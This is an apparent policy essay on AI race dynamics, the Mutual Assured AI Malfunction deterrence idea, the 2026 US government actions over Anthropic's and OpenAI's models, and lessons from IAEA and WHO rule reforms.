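Supporters of a race reply that China will build superintelligence anyway, so American restraint would only decide who wins. Katzke and Futerman disagree. They think superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

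In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, so a state needs to be only about 11% confident that its rival will hold back. That is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could survive with quite imperfect inspections.

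The result depends heavily on the points, which are only illustrative. Changing two of them gives very different answers:

| Points for racing alone | Points for being left behind | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 11% |
| 9 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −50 | 86% |
| 9 | −50 | 98% |
| 12 | 0 | No level is enough |

The last row is a prisoner's dilemma. A government that thinks it could win safely, or that fears defeat more than anything else, will want near-certainty before it stops. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example. If American leaders saw a 10% chance of losing control of their own AI and a 20% chance that China would build one if they didn't, and considered Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they would go ahead.

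Aschenbrenner's more ambitious reply was that a healthy lead would make America safer, because it could use part of the lead for safety work and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would neither attack first nor refuse the terms. It also assumes that Washington would actually use the time for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. A lead is also hard to use this way. If the rival is six months behind and getting closer, a five-month pause may feel much too dangerous to the people who would have to order it.

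It is unclear whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues find no obvious sign, at least in public, that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they trace much of the talk of a race to American technology companies that would gain from it. They also point out that Washington let Nvidia sell China some powerful chips, which would be strange if the two countries were in a race for survival. Supporters of racing can fairly answer that public behaviour proves little, as the secret Soviet germ-weapons programme showed. But this uncertainty makes inspections more valuable, because they would raise p whatever China's intentions were.

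Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also use a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. The philosopher Leonard Dung worked on both this paper and the one with Rendall, so it adds less independent support than it seems to.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, reject the Manhattan Project as a model but borrow from the nuclear deterrence that followed it. They imagine the commission's plan as a compound in the American desert, full of chips and top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals. Satellites could easily see it and missiles could easily hit it. They think China would not wait for the compound to produce a weapon or an accident. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, so they are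 unlikely to be hostile to the industry.

Under their alternative, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the threat of sabotage deters each state from seeking sole control of superintelligence. Rivals would start by spying. They could then secretly corrupt the training data or make the chips fail more often, and after that openly attack the cooling and power systems with computer viruses. Bombing the data centre would be one of the last steps, followed only by wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists, and that governments need to keep it stable by making the steps of escalation clear, putting data centres far from cities, and agreeing not to fortify them. They compare this last idea to the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that both would stay vulnerable.

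An important difference between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is when a state must act. A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards, so it can wait until missiles are in the air. Under MAIM, a state threatens to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, which requires noticing the rival's progress in time and then doing enough damage. A partly successful cyberattack might delay the project by a month and prompt its owners to store copies of the weights elsewhere.

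Noticing a dangerous training run in time could be very hard. A missile silo is recognizable, whereas a dangerous training run may take place in the same building, on the same chips, as a service that helps students with homework. Hendrycks and colleagues expect spies to detect such runs, and suggest that an AI inspector might one day check a site and report only whether it complied. In 2025 they thought a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or the chat program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. That was probably true, but a company that took the threat of sabotage seriously would fix this weakness first.

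Even a well-informed spy would need to know what counts as crossing the line. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI research that runs entirely without people. But automation can increase gradually, with AI first writing some of the code, then most of it, then choosing which experiments to run. The Chinese and US governments might each sincerely draw the line just beyond whatever their own companies were doing. A private company could also cross the line without any national bid for dominance, and a foreign government could then attack its power station.

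Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) worry in *Against racing to AGI* that MAIM's warning could lead developers to protect their projects against hackers and other saboteurs. Only the threat of missiles would then remain, which would be dangerously unstable. They also doubt that deterrence could halt AI permanently. Still, they consider it a promising alternative to racing, because each side would slow the other down instead of speeding itself up. Given these limits, MAIM is better understood as a temporary way to delay AI development than as something to depend on for decades, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend it to last that long.

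### Races against absent rivals

The Manhattan Project began as a race with Germany, but in late 1944 American investigators following the Allied armies found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German project was years behind. The investigators' chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, later recalled telling an officer that America would now have no need to use its own bomb. The officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

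Work at Los Alamos went on faster than ever. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left in December 1944 because he no longer saw a reason to build the bomb, but almost nobody followed him. Wellerstein writes that the bomb was originally meant to deter a German one, and that as the investment grew, people came to assume the United States would use it whether or not its enemy had one. Some scientists in Chicago tried to reopen the question in 1945, but the few officials who made the decision did not take them seriously.

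Starting the Manhattan Project was still reasonable. German chemists had discovered fission, and in 1942 nobody in Washington could know how little the German government would do with the discovery. The failure came later, when the evidence changed and the programme had no procedure for reconsidering whether to continue. An AI crash programme could at least include such a procedure from the beginning, with a set date for an outsider to review what the rival is actually doing.

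The "missile gap" shows that estimates of a rival's progress can be wrong. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence analysts thought the country could have 500 long-range missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 partly on the claim that America was falling behind. In September 1961, after spy satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was well ahead, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

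Some fears of a rival have been justified, including the fear that Moscow would build a hydrogen bomb. But the mistaken estimate of Soviet missiles was corrected in only about four years, because satellites can photograph missile bases. A mistaken belief about a secret Chinese AI project could last longer. The companies best placed to know how the United States and China compare in AI also sell to the governments that would pay for a race.

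### Operation Warp Speed

Crash programmes can produce things other than weapons. In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to produce COVID-19 vaccines, and spent more than $10 billion on it. Officials backed six candidates using three different technologies. They paid companies to make doses before trials had shown whether the vaccines worked, knowing that doses of any failed vaccine would be thrown away. Pfizer turned down development money but accepted an order for 100 million doses worth almost $2 billion. Regulators authorised its vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later.

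The programme had several of the Manhattan Project's advantages. Scientists had the virus's genetic sequence by January 2020 and had studied related viruses for years. The programme had one clear product, and the government was the main buyer. It also had an outside regulator, which insisted on about two months of safety data after vaccination even though the White House was impatient. Vaccinating the public went less well. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of 2020 and reached about three million.

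Most objections to an AI race don't apply to a programme like this. China would have no reason to bomb a project that repaired the software in American hospitals, and might well want the same repairs for its own hospitals. Such a project creates no decisive advantage and needs little secrecy. But some defensive projects are more threatening. A shield that could stop every missile would leave a rival unable to retaliate, and under MAIM even a bombproof data centre would alarm a rival.

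The harder problem is finding defensive work with a clear end point. Samuel Hammond, an American policy writer, called in 2023 for a Manhattan Project for AI safety, but there is no test of whether a superintelligent AI is safe comparable to the trials that show whether a vaccine prevents disease. Moving the country's computer systems to post-quantum encryption suits the Warp Speed approach much better. The standards exist, officials can count the systems that still need changing, and the government could pay for the technicians that small organisations lack. Tamper-proof ways of checking what AI chips are doing would be another good candidate, since the government could fund several designs at once and invite outsiders to break them. If one worked, Washington and Beijing could also more easily trust each other enough not to race.

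## What changes when national security agencies decide who may use AI?

In 2026 the US government took a much bigger part in deciding who could use the AI models that companies had already built, although it did not launch a crash programme to build superintelligence. In June, government demands led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for everyone and OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

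### How something becomes a security issue

In their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde called this kind of change securitization. A speaker, usually someone in authority, claims that something threatens the survival of a state or of something else people value. This claim is only a "securitizing move" until the audience accepts it. The speaker can then take exceptional measures that would normally break the rules, such as acting in secret or without a vote.

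In the spring of 2020, for example, ministers in many countries warned that a new virus could overwhelm their hospitals. Most people believed them, and governments closed schools and confined people to their homes by decree. Securitization theory explains how the ministers got permission to act. It doesn't imply that they were wrong, and the danger was real. Buzan and colleagues still thought that issues were usually better handled through ordinary politics, because people can argue about costs there.

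The definition helps to distinguish changes in authority from changes in wording. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and that June its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 commentary by Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI, a London defence think tank, counts both changes as signs of securitization. The new names reflected new priorities, but neither institute gained the power to stop a company from releasing a model.

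### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for work such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two, because it thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons and surveillance law did not account for what AI could do.

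On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or he might compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. He was treating Anthropic as both dangerous and essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump accused it of putting American lives at risk and told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. *Who Governs the Machine?*, a Hudson Institute report by Tsiporah Fried, notes that officials had never before labelled an American company a supply chain risk.

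The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed. On 27 August the San Francisco court found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. The government's entire written justification was a four-page memo, and officials had backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic could still access Claude after the Pentagon had installed it. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Their only remaining argument was that they could not trust the company.

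On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the Pentagon could exclude Claude under a 2018 law on federal purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing in May, two judges had worried that Claude was unpredictable. The third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, saw no evidence of malice and called the Pentagon's decision "a spectacular overreach", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

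On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, but the San Francisco ruling forbids the much broader boycott.

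### Executive Order 14409

A different concern, AI's ability to find security flaws, led to the next measures. In April, Anthropic disclosed how good its Mythos Preview model was at this. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, the disclosure alarmed an administration that had spent a year dismantling AI rules. In May, the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

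On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the NSA consults other officials and then decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of how well a model can hack. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", whom officials help to select. The government can therefore see a model well before the public does. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* quotes a critic who noted that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and who thought the order still laid the groundwork for licensing. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

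Other parts of the order are ordinary public service. Officials must set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, and they must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools.

A presidential memorandum followed on 5 June. It requires national security agencies to buy from several AI suppliers and to write contracts that stop any company from disabling or altering a system without government approval, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). Agencies must drop suppliers that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can seek waivers. The memorandum also bans unlawful surveillance of Americans. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the two documents together as a more cautious approach. The contract rule is a more proportionate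 answer to the Pentagon's worry about Anthropic than the supply chain label was, because a customer can reasonably insist that a supplier not switch off a system the customer has bought, and can go elsewhere if the supplier won't agree.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, alongside Mythos 5, a more powerful version with fewer limits on hacking. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly check its customers' nationality, so it switched them off for everyone.

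Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted them to it, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. Anthropic replied that the flaw was limited and that other companies' models had similar ones. The government published no evidence, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

Lutnick's order singled out foreigners because it was based on export law. American rules treat showing a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so an export order could apply to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Such rules make sense for a company that ships machine tools or shares blueprints with a few engineers, but they fit poorly with an online service that has millions of users. They also didn't match the danger very well, since a jailbreak works as well for an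 American criminal as for a foreign one.

In late June officials let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5. Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the order.

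This was an exceptional measure, because one letter cut off access to a product that people around the world were using, without a public hearing or published reasons. It is less clear that an audience had accepted the claim behind it. Congress had not voted, Anthropic obeyed while disputing the need, and a group of technology and security executives signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. Scholars have long complained that securitization theory is vague about who the audience is. In this case, only a few officials had to be persuaded before the order took effect.

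### What happened after June

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 generally, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. The company said that officials had asked for this. Officials approved a wider launch in early July. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, argues that a request means something different when the government has just shut down a competitor's model.

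Conner is right about GPT-5.6. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but two weeks earlier it had seen what officials could do. In one respect the arrangement was worse for the company than a formal licence, because a licensing law would normally specify the standard it had to meet and allow it to appeal.

Officials finished the detailed rules for the voluntary reviews at the start of August and decided not to publish them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the rules cover only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but do not clearly define those abilities or risks. The rules were still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, so it is hard to say whether the reviews have since become more or less voluntary. In December, the dispute over AI and cryptography showed that the NSA was also taking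 an interest in the companies' research, before there was a model to release.

### The critics' predictions

The RUSI commentary warned in June that securitization would produce criteria that outsiders could not see, and it has. The National Cyber Director also told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models, according to Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*. In 2025, CAISI had published a critical assessment of China's DeepSeek models, which was useful to any company considering them.

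Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and the questions might reveal which attacks the NSA fears most. But the agency could keep its questions secret while publishing who reviews a model, how long they have and what happens if they object.

The June suspension also confirmed worries about the effect on allies, though it lasted only 18 days. Fried reports that a French government advisory council called it "the materialization of the kill switch". In August it was still unclear whether any foreign government would get early access under the new rules, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The lasting damage is hard to measure because European governments wanted their own AI industry well before June, and building one takes years. But a French hospital choosing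 an AI supplier now has to consider that US officials might cut off its access overnight.

Hurel thought capture was the more serious risk. The word usually means that a regulator serves the industry it regulates, but she meant that a government gains influence over what companies sell because each has to negotiate with it alone. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI delayed a planned launch, and Anthropic promised cooperation on models it had not yet built, but Anthropic also kept its two restrictions, sued, and won one of its cases. Conner suggests that a president could secretly give a favoured party or company early access. That is a good reason to want published rules, but nobody has shown that it has happened.

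Reviewing models also worsens the conflict between the NSA's roles in attack and defence. The agency kept using Mythos Preview even though the Pentagon, to which it belongs, had banned Anthropic's products. *The Cairo Review* cites reports that the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The agency that decides which models are covered may therefore want to use them itself, and has a reason to get them before anyone else.

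The prediction about open-weight models came true most clearly. The rules agreed in August exclude them, even though many of the best are Chinese and only months behind the leading American models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist saying a voluntary scheme was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models, which is fair. Officials had considered other measures, such as making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches.

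That doesn't explain why American open-weight models should be exempt. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off within hours, whereas a developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. So a review before release is more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed one, but the government chose to review only the closed ones.

### The case for the security agencies

Security agencies know things that other testers don't. The NSA has searched for flaws in software for decades, and its staff have clearance to read intelligence about foreign hackers. A university team might discover that a model can break into a particular kind of network, but the team would not know whether a foreign intelligence service already had the same method or was trying to get it from that model.

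National security agencies can also act quickly. Lutnick's order came three days after Fable 5 went on sale. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, a regulator that needed months of consultation would have acted too late. Even Conner accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily. He wants Congress to create that power and attach conditions, including disclosure and court review.

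Fried also argues, on democratic grounds, that elected leaders, courts and military commanders should decide what vague terms like "autonomous weapon" and "mass surveillance" cover, not a supplier. If every company wrote its own limits, an operation might comply with one supplier's terms and break another's. She thinks a supplier that could suspend its service in a crisis would have a veto over the state.

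The San Francisco court found that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude or enforce its limits technically, which weakens her last point. Her point about interpretation is stronger, but it supports the government's right to choose another supplier, not to punish the company for refusing. Anthropic never disputed the government's right to switch, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do so.

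The agencies' technical advantage also has limits. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners and found agreement that the government lacks independent capacity to test AI systems. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the survey, but most respondents had little reason to play down their own government's abilities. And expertise in hacking has not always kept the public safe. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years so that it could exploit it. In 2017 someone leaked the NSA's attack code, and hackers used it to build a virus that disrupted British hospitals, an attack the American and British governments blamed on North Korea.

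### Access under European law

The European Union can also demand access to AI models, but under a published law. The AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office request documents from developers of general-purpose models. The office can also evaluate the models itself if the documents aren't enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk. When it requests access to a model, it must give the legal basis and its reasons.

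| | US reviews under Order 14409 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides which models are covered | The director of the NSA | The European Commission |
| Criteria | Classified test and unpublished rules | Published law, including a compute threshold |
| Open-weight models | Excluded | Included if they pose systemic risk |
| If a developer refuses | No penalty in the order | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
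| How to challenge a decision | The order creates no right to sue | EU courts |

The European system is easier to defend in principle, but there has been less time to test it, since the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026. Hurel notes that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. The AI Office also has no intelligence officers, and the Act does not apply to military and national security uses, so it would not have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

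Europe's example shows that a government can have a legal right to inspect a company's most sensitive product without keeping the rules secret from everyone else.

### Gradual nationalisation

*The Cairo Review* describes what happened in Washington as gradual or "soft" nationalisation, in which the government leaves the companies in private hands but takes over some of the decisions their owners would normally make. The government first asks for tests and reports so that it can see what the companies are doing. It then attaches conditions to releases, and later brings companies into classified work and gives them priority access to chips and power. It might seize a company outright only if these steps failed or a crisis struck.

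Events have not followed this sequence exactly. Anthropic was supplying classified networks in 2025, before anyone in Washington tried to control its releases, and in May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements for such work with eight AI companies. But the general idea broadly fits. President Trump has shown interest in taking public stakes in leading AI companies, as the government did with the chip maker Intel in 2025, and a draft Senate bill mentions "potential nationalization" as a response to superintelligence.

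Chinese officials start with more power over companies and so have less need to seize them. They can require developers to register models, decide who gets state-funded computing power, and use government purchasing to reward firms that follow national plans. *The Cairo Review* calls this "state steering". If Beijing steers too much, it risks driving away the engineers and entrepreneurs who made the companies valuable. A lab that spent its time reporting to officials could fall behind even with plenty of chips.

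Analysts disagree about how separate Chinese companies are from the state. *The Cairo Review* finds no evidence that the leading AI developers are deeply involved in China's military industry. Fried quotes an American think tank's view that the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". The disagreement matters because each government may treat the other's steps as preparation for military use. Chinese analysts already cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's principles limit the state.

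### Nuclear thinking or hacking ability?

The nuclear template explains little of what the US government did in 2026. On the day Lutnick lifted the export controls, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the abilities of the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. But the executive order doesn't mention nuclear weapons, and the test it created is about hacking. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began before Mythos appeared and was mainly about who sets the terms of a military contract. The order and the dispute would probably have happened even if nobody had compared AI to nuclear weapons. Without Mythos, though, it is hard to see why a president who disliked AI regulation would have signed the order in June.

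The methods have Cold War roots, but the closest precedent for the export order is US encryption policy. The US government classed strong encryption software as a munition until 1996 and kept restricting its export for some years afterward. Companies sold weaker versions abroad, and people in other countries wrote their own strong encryption. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000.

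Comparing AI to nuclear weapons may still affect how governments treat it. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, rejects the comparison because the same chips run video games and medical scanners. He has a commercial motive, since he wants to sell chips to China, but *The Cairo Review* makes a similar point without that motive. When the head of an AI company likens its product to a nuclear weapon, American officials see a reason to take control of it, and Chinese officials may conclude that it is part of an American weapons programme.

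The order's focus on hacking also leaves a gap that a nuclear or pandemic template might have helped fill. A model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would not meet the order's threshold. The unpublished August rules may cover such a model, since they refer more broadly to national security risks, but companies outside the talks have no way to check.

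## Have nuclear and health institutions adapted to new problems before?

People who defend the nuclear and health models point out that the IAEA and the WHO both rewrote their main rules after missing something important. They argue that if nuclear inspectors could switch from checking a government's records to looking for secret centrifuges, an AI agency could adapt to software. They seldom want exact copies of today's institutions.

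### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

In the 1980s Iraq was trying to build a nuclear bomb even though it belonged to the NPT, had a full safeguards agreement and received regular IAEA inspections. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with much wider powers found a large secret programme. Some of the work had taken place in buildings next to those the IAEA was visiting, according to Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*.

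The inspectors had not looked next door because routine visits covered only "strategic points", the places in a declared plant where they and the government had agreed to take measurements. They could request a special inspection elsewhere, but diplomats had come to see such requests as accusations, and the director general needed a compelling case before making a request.

The reporting rules had gaps too. A government didn't have to send the IAEA the design of a new plant until 180 days before it brought in nuclear material, so it could secretly build almost an entire enrichment plant without breaking its agreement. Governments also didn't have to report sales of nuclear equipment, and Iraq bought a lot of equipment abroad.

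Some of the early limits on nuclear inspections came more from habit than from law. When states drafted the standard safeguards agreement in 1970 and 1971, they rejected a proposal to limit inspectors to the material a government had declared. The agreement covers "all" nuclear material in peaceful use. But for twenty years inspectors mostly checked that declared material was where it should be. They did that well, and made little effort to find out whether a government had declared everything.

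### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's board began with changes that needed no new treaty. In 1992 it asked governments to submit designs for nuclear facilities much earlier. In 1993 it accepted intelligence from a member state as grounds for demanding a special inspection in North Korea, which refused. In 1995 it let inspectors test for traces of nuclear material anywhere they already had access.

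Wider access required new legal authority. IAEA staff produced a draft in June 1996, and a committee open to every member state negotiated it until the following April. The board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. Each country that wants an additional protocol signs its own version with the agency, in addition to its existing agreement.

A country with a protocol must describe its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, including workshops that make centrifuge parts and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. They can also ask to visit other places to resolve a question. The government may cover sensitive equipment, provided the inspectors can still get their answer. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule, and Rosenthal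 and colleagues describe how the IAEA consulted that treaty during its review.

To take an environmental sample, an inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth and sends the cloth to a laboratory. Enrichment releases uranium particles too small to see, and their isotopes show how highly enriched the uranium is. In 2003 Iran renovated a workshop in Tehran before letting inspectors take samples there. The inspectors still found enriched uranium, and Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges in the building. Analysts at the IAEA's headquarters also compare what governments declare with satellite images, scientific papers and trade records.

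The protocol can also prompt a government to disclose undeclared nuclear work. South Korea's came into force in 2004. That summer, its officials told the IAEA that government scientists had used lasers to enrich a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000, which the agency had not known.

The IAEA has kept changing its methods since then. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains how analysts list the ways a country could get material for a bomb and estimate how long each would take. Inspectors then concentrate on the quicker routes and the most sensitive material. The latest version of this method has reduced the expected number of inspections or left it unchanged for almost all countries.

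An AI inspectorate could make a similar list of the ways a country might acquire a dangerous model. The country could train one, steal one, train a cheaper one on another model's outputs, or wait a few months and download one. Downloading would often be the easiest route, and inspectors could do nothing about it.

### What the protocol cost and who accepted it

Rosenthal and colleagues credit the agreement to American leadership backed by the top of the US government, good technical work by IAEA staff, and the nuclear powers' willingness to accept some of the measures themselves. The United States accepted all the measures, while Russia and China accepted only those that concerned their dealings with countries without nuclear weapons. Iraq had lost a war and had no influence over the outcome, which also helped.

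Governments that wanted a stronger IAEA had to compromise with those worried about costs to industry. Countries therefore report exports of specialised nuclear equipment but do not routinely report imports, and nobody systematically checks the reports. The lists of equipment to be reported also leave out dual-use equipment, which has both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

The protocol is voluntary, and countries were slow to sign up. By March 2009, almost twelve years after the board approved it, 90 countries had one in force. Kerr and Nikitin (2017), writing for the US Congress, counted 129. In June 2025, the IAEA counted 144, while another 47 countries had safeguards agreements but still lacked a protocol. Guinea and Somalia have since joined.

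Once a country has a protocol, the agency must still evaluate whether the country is hiding anything. According to a June statement by the EU (2026), the agency had concluded that all nuclear material in 75 countries was in peaceful use, and was still evaluating 63 others with protocols.

A country can also stop cooperating. Iran agreed to apply the protocol as part of the 2015 nuclear deal, which President Trump left in 2018. In February 2021 Iran told the IAEA that it would stop applying the protocol, according to a timeline by ABC17 News. A year after the Israeli and US strikes of June 2025, the EU said the agency still could not verify the highly enriched uranium that Iran had previously declared. Despite the improvements, inspectors could not do their original job of checking declared material in one of the countries that worried them most.

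### The health regulations before and after SARS

The WHO's first disease regulations, adopted in 1951, covered six diseases. By 1981 they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Governments had to report those three but did not have to report a completely new disease.

Member states asked for a revision of the International Health Regulations in 1995. Peru had recently suffered a cholera epidemic and India an outbreak of plague, and both had lost trade and tourism because other countries overreacted. Work on the revision then moved slowly for years.

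SARS appeared in southern China in November 2002. It wasn't on the list, so the regulations didn't require China to report it. Chinese officials first reported it to the WHO in February 2003, after the WHO asked about rumours of a strange pneumonia. The disease reached almost 30 countries and territories and killed 774 people. States finished the revision in May 2005, less than two years after the outbreak ended.

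The new regulations largely replaced the short list with the flow chart's general test, which also covers chemical and radioactive hazards. This change is probably the best precedent for AI in either field, because a rule listing the AI dangers known in 2026 could soon be as outdated as the old list of diseases.

WHO regulations bind every member state automatically unless its government objects by a deadline. The 2005 version therefore took effect almost everywhere in June 2007, while the Additional Protocol took two decades to reach 129 countries. An AI agreement could use the same opt-out rule, but the health regulations were also easier to accept because they involved no inspections.

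Governments struggled to carry out the 2005 International Health Regulations. They had promised to build up their laboratories and disease surveillance by 2012, but by 2014 only about a third said they had done so. When Ebola broke out in West Africa that year, the WHO took more than four months after Guinea confirmed the outbreak to declare an international emergency.

COVID-19 led to another round of changes to the International Health Regulations. The United States started the process by proposing amendments in January 2022, and governments eventually submitted more than 300 in total. They adopted a much shorter package in June 2024, which took effect in September 2025. It created a higher level of alert, called a "pandemic emergency", and a committee that can help countries follow the rules but cannot enforce them. Governments rejected a proposal for an earlier warning, below the level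 of a full emergency. Eleven countries opted out of the package. Seven did so because their parliaments had to approve it first, and the other four included the United States.

### How long the changes took

| Change | Problem came to light | States agreed | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier notice of nuclear plant designs | 1991 | 1992 | Country by country; Iran accepted it only in 2003 |
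| Additional Protocol | 1991 | 1997 | Country by country; 146 by June 2026 |
| New health regulations | 2003, with a revision under way since 1995 | 2005 | 2007 |
| More nerve agents on the chemical weapons list | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
| Health amendments after COVID-19 | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |

Six years passed between the discoveries in Iraq and the protocol. If the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls threefold a year, it falls 729-fold in six years; at tenfold a year, it falls a millionfold. A compute limit that negotiators set at the start of six-year talks would be useless by the end.

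The faster changes in the table show how an AI agreement might keep up with new problems. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a type of nerve agent that was not on the chemical treaty's lists. The treaty has a simplified procedure for changing those lists, so members could add such agents in November 2019 without renegotiating the rest of the treaty.

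Al Ramiah and colleagues want something similar for compute thresholds. An expert panel would meet regularly to revise them, and regulators would have the power to act quickly. The panel would use broad tests of ability as a guide and could lower the threshold when a new model matched an older one's results with less compute.

This would keep the number up to date, but the number might be the wrong thing to check. The IAEA's 1997 reform sent inspectors to new places to look for different evidence, rather than only adjusting the significant quantity of plutonium, and that required governments' consent. An AI agency that had spent years counting chips would need similar consent before it could read companies' internal records. Negotiators could reduce the delay in getting consent by writing several inspection methods into the first treaty and letting the agency's board switch between them,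 though many governments would hesitate to sign something so open-ended.

### Reform without a Hiroshima

States reformed nuclear and health rules in the 1990s and 2000s without a demonstration of danger as clear as Hiroshima, which critics say states will need before they accept strong controls on AI. Iraq had not finished a bomb, and SARS killed fewer people than flu kills in an ordinary week. But nobody could seriously deny what had happened, and each case exposed a specific gap in the rules.

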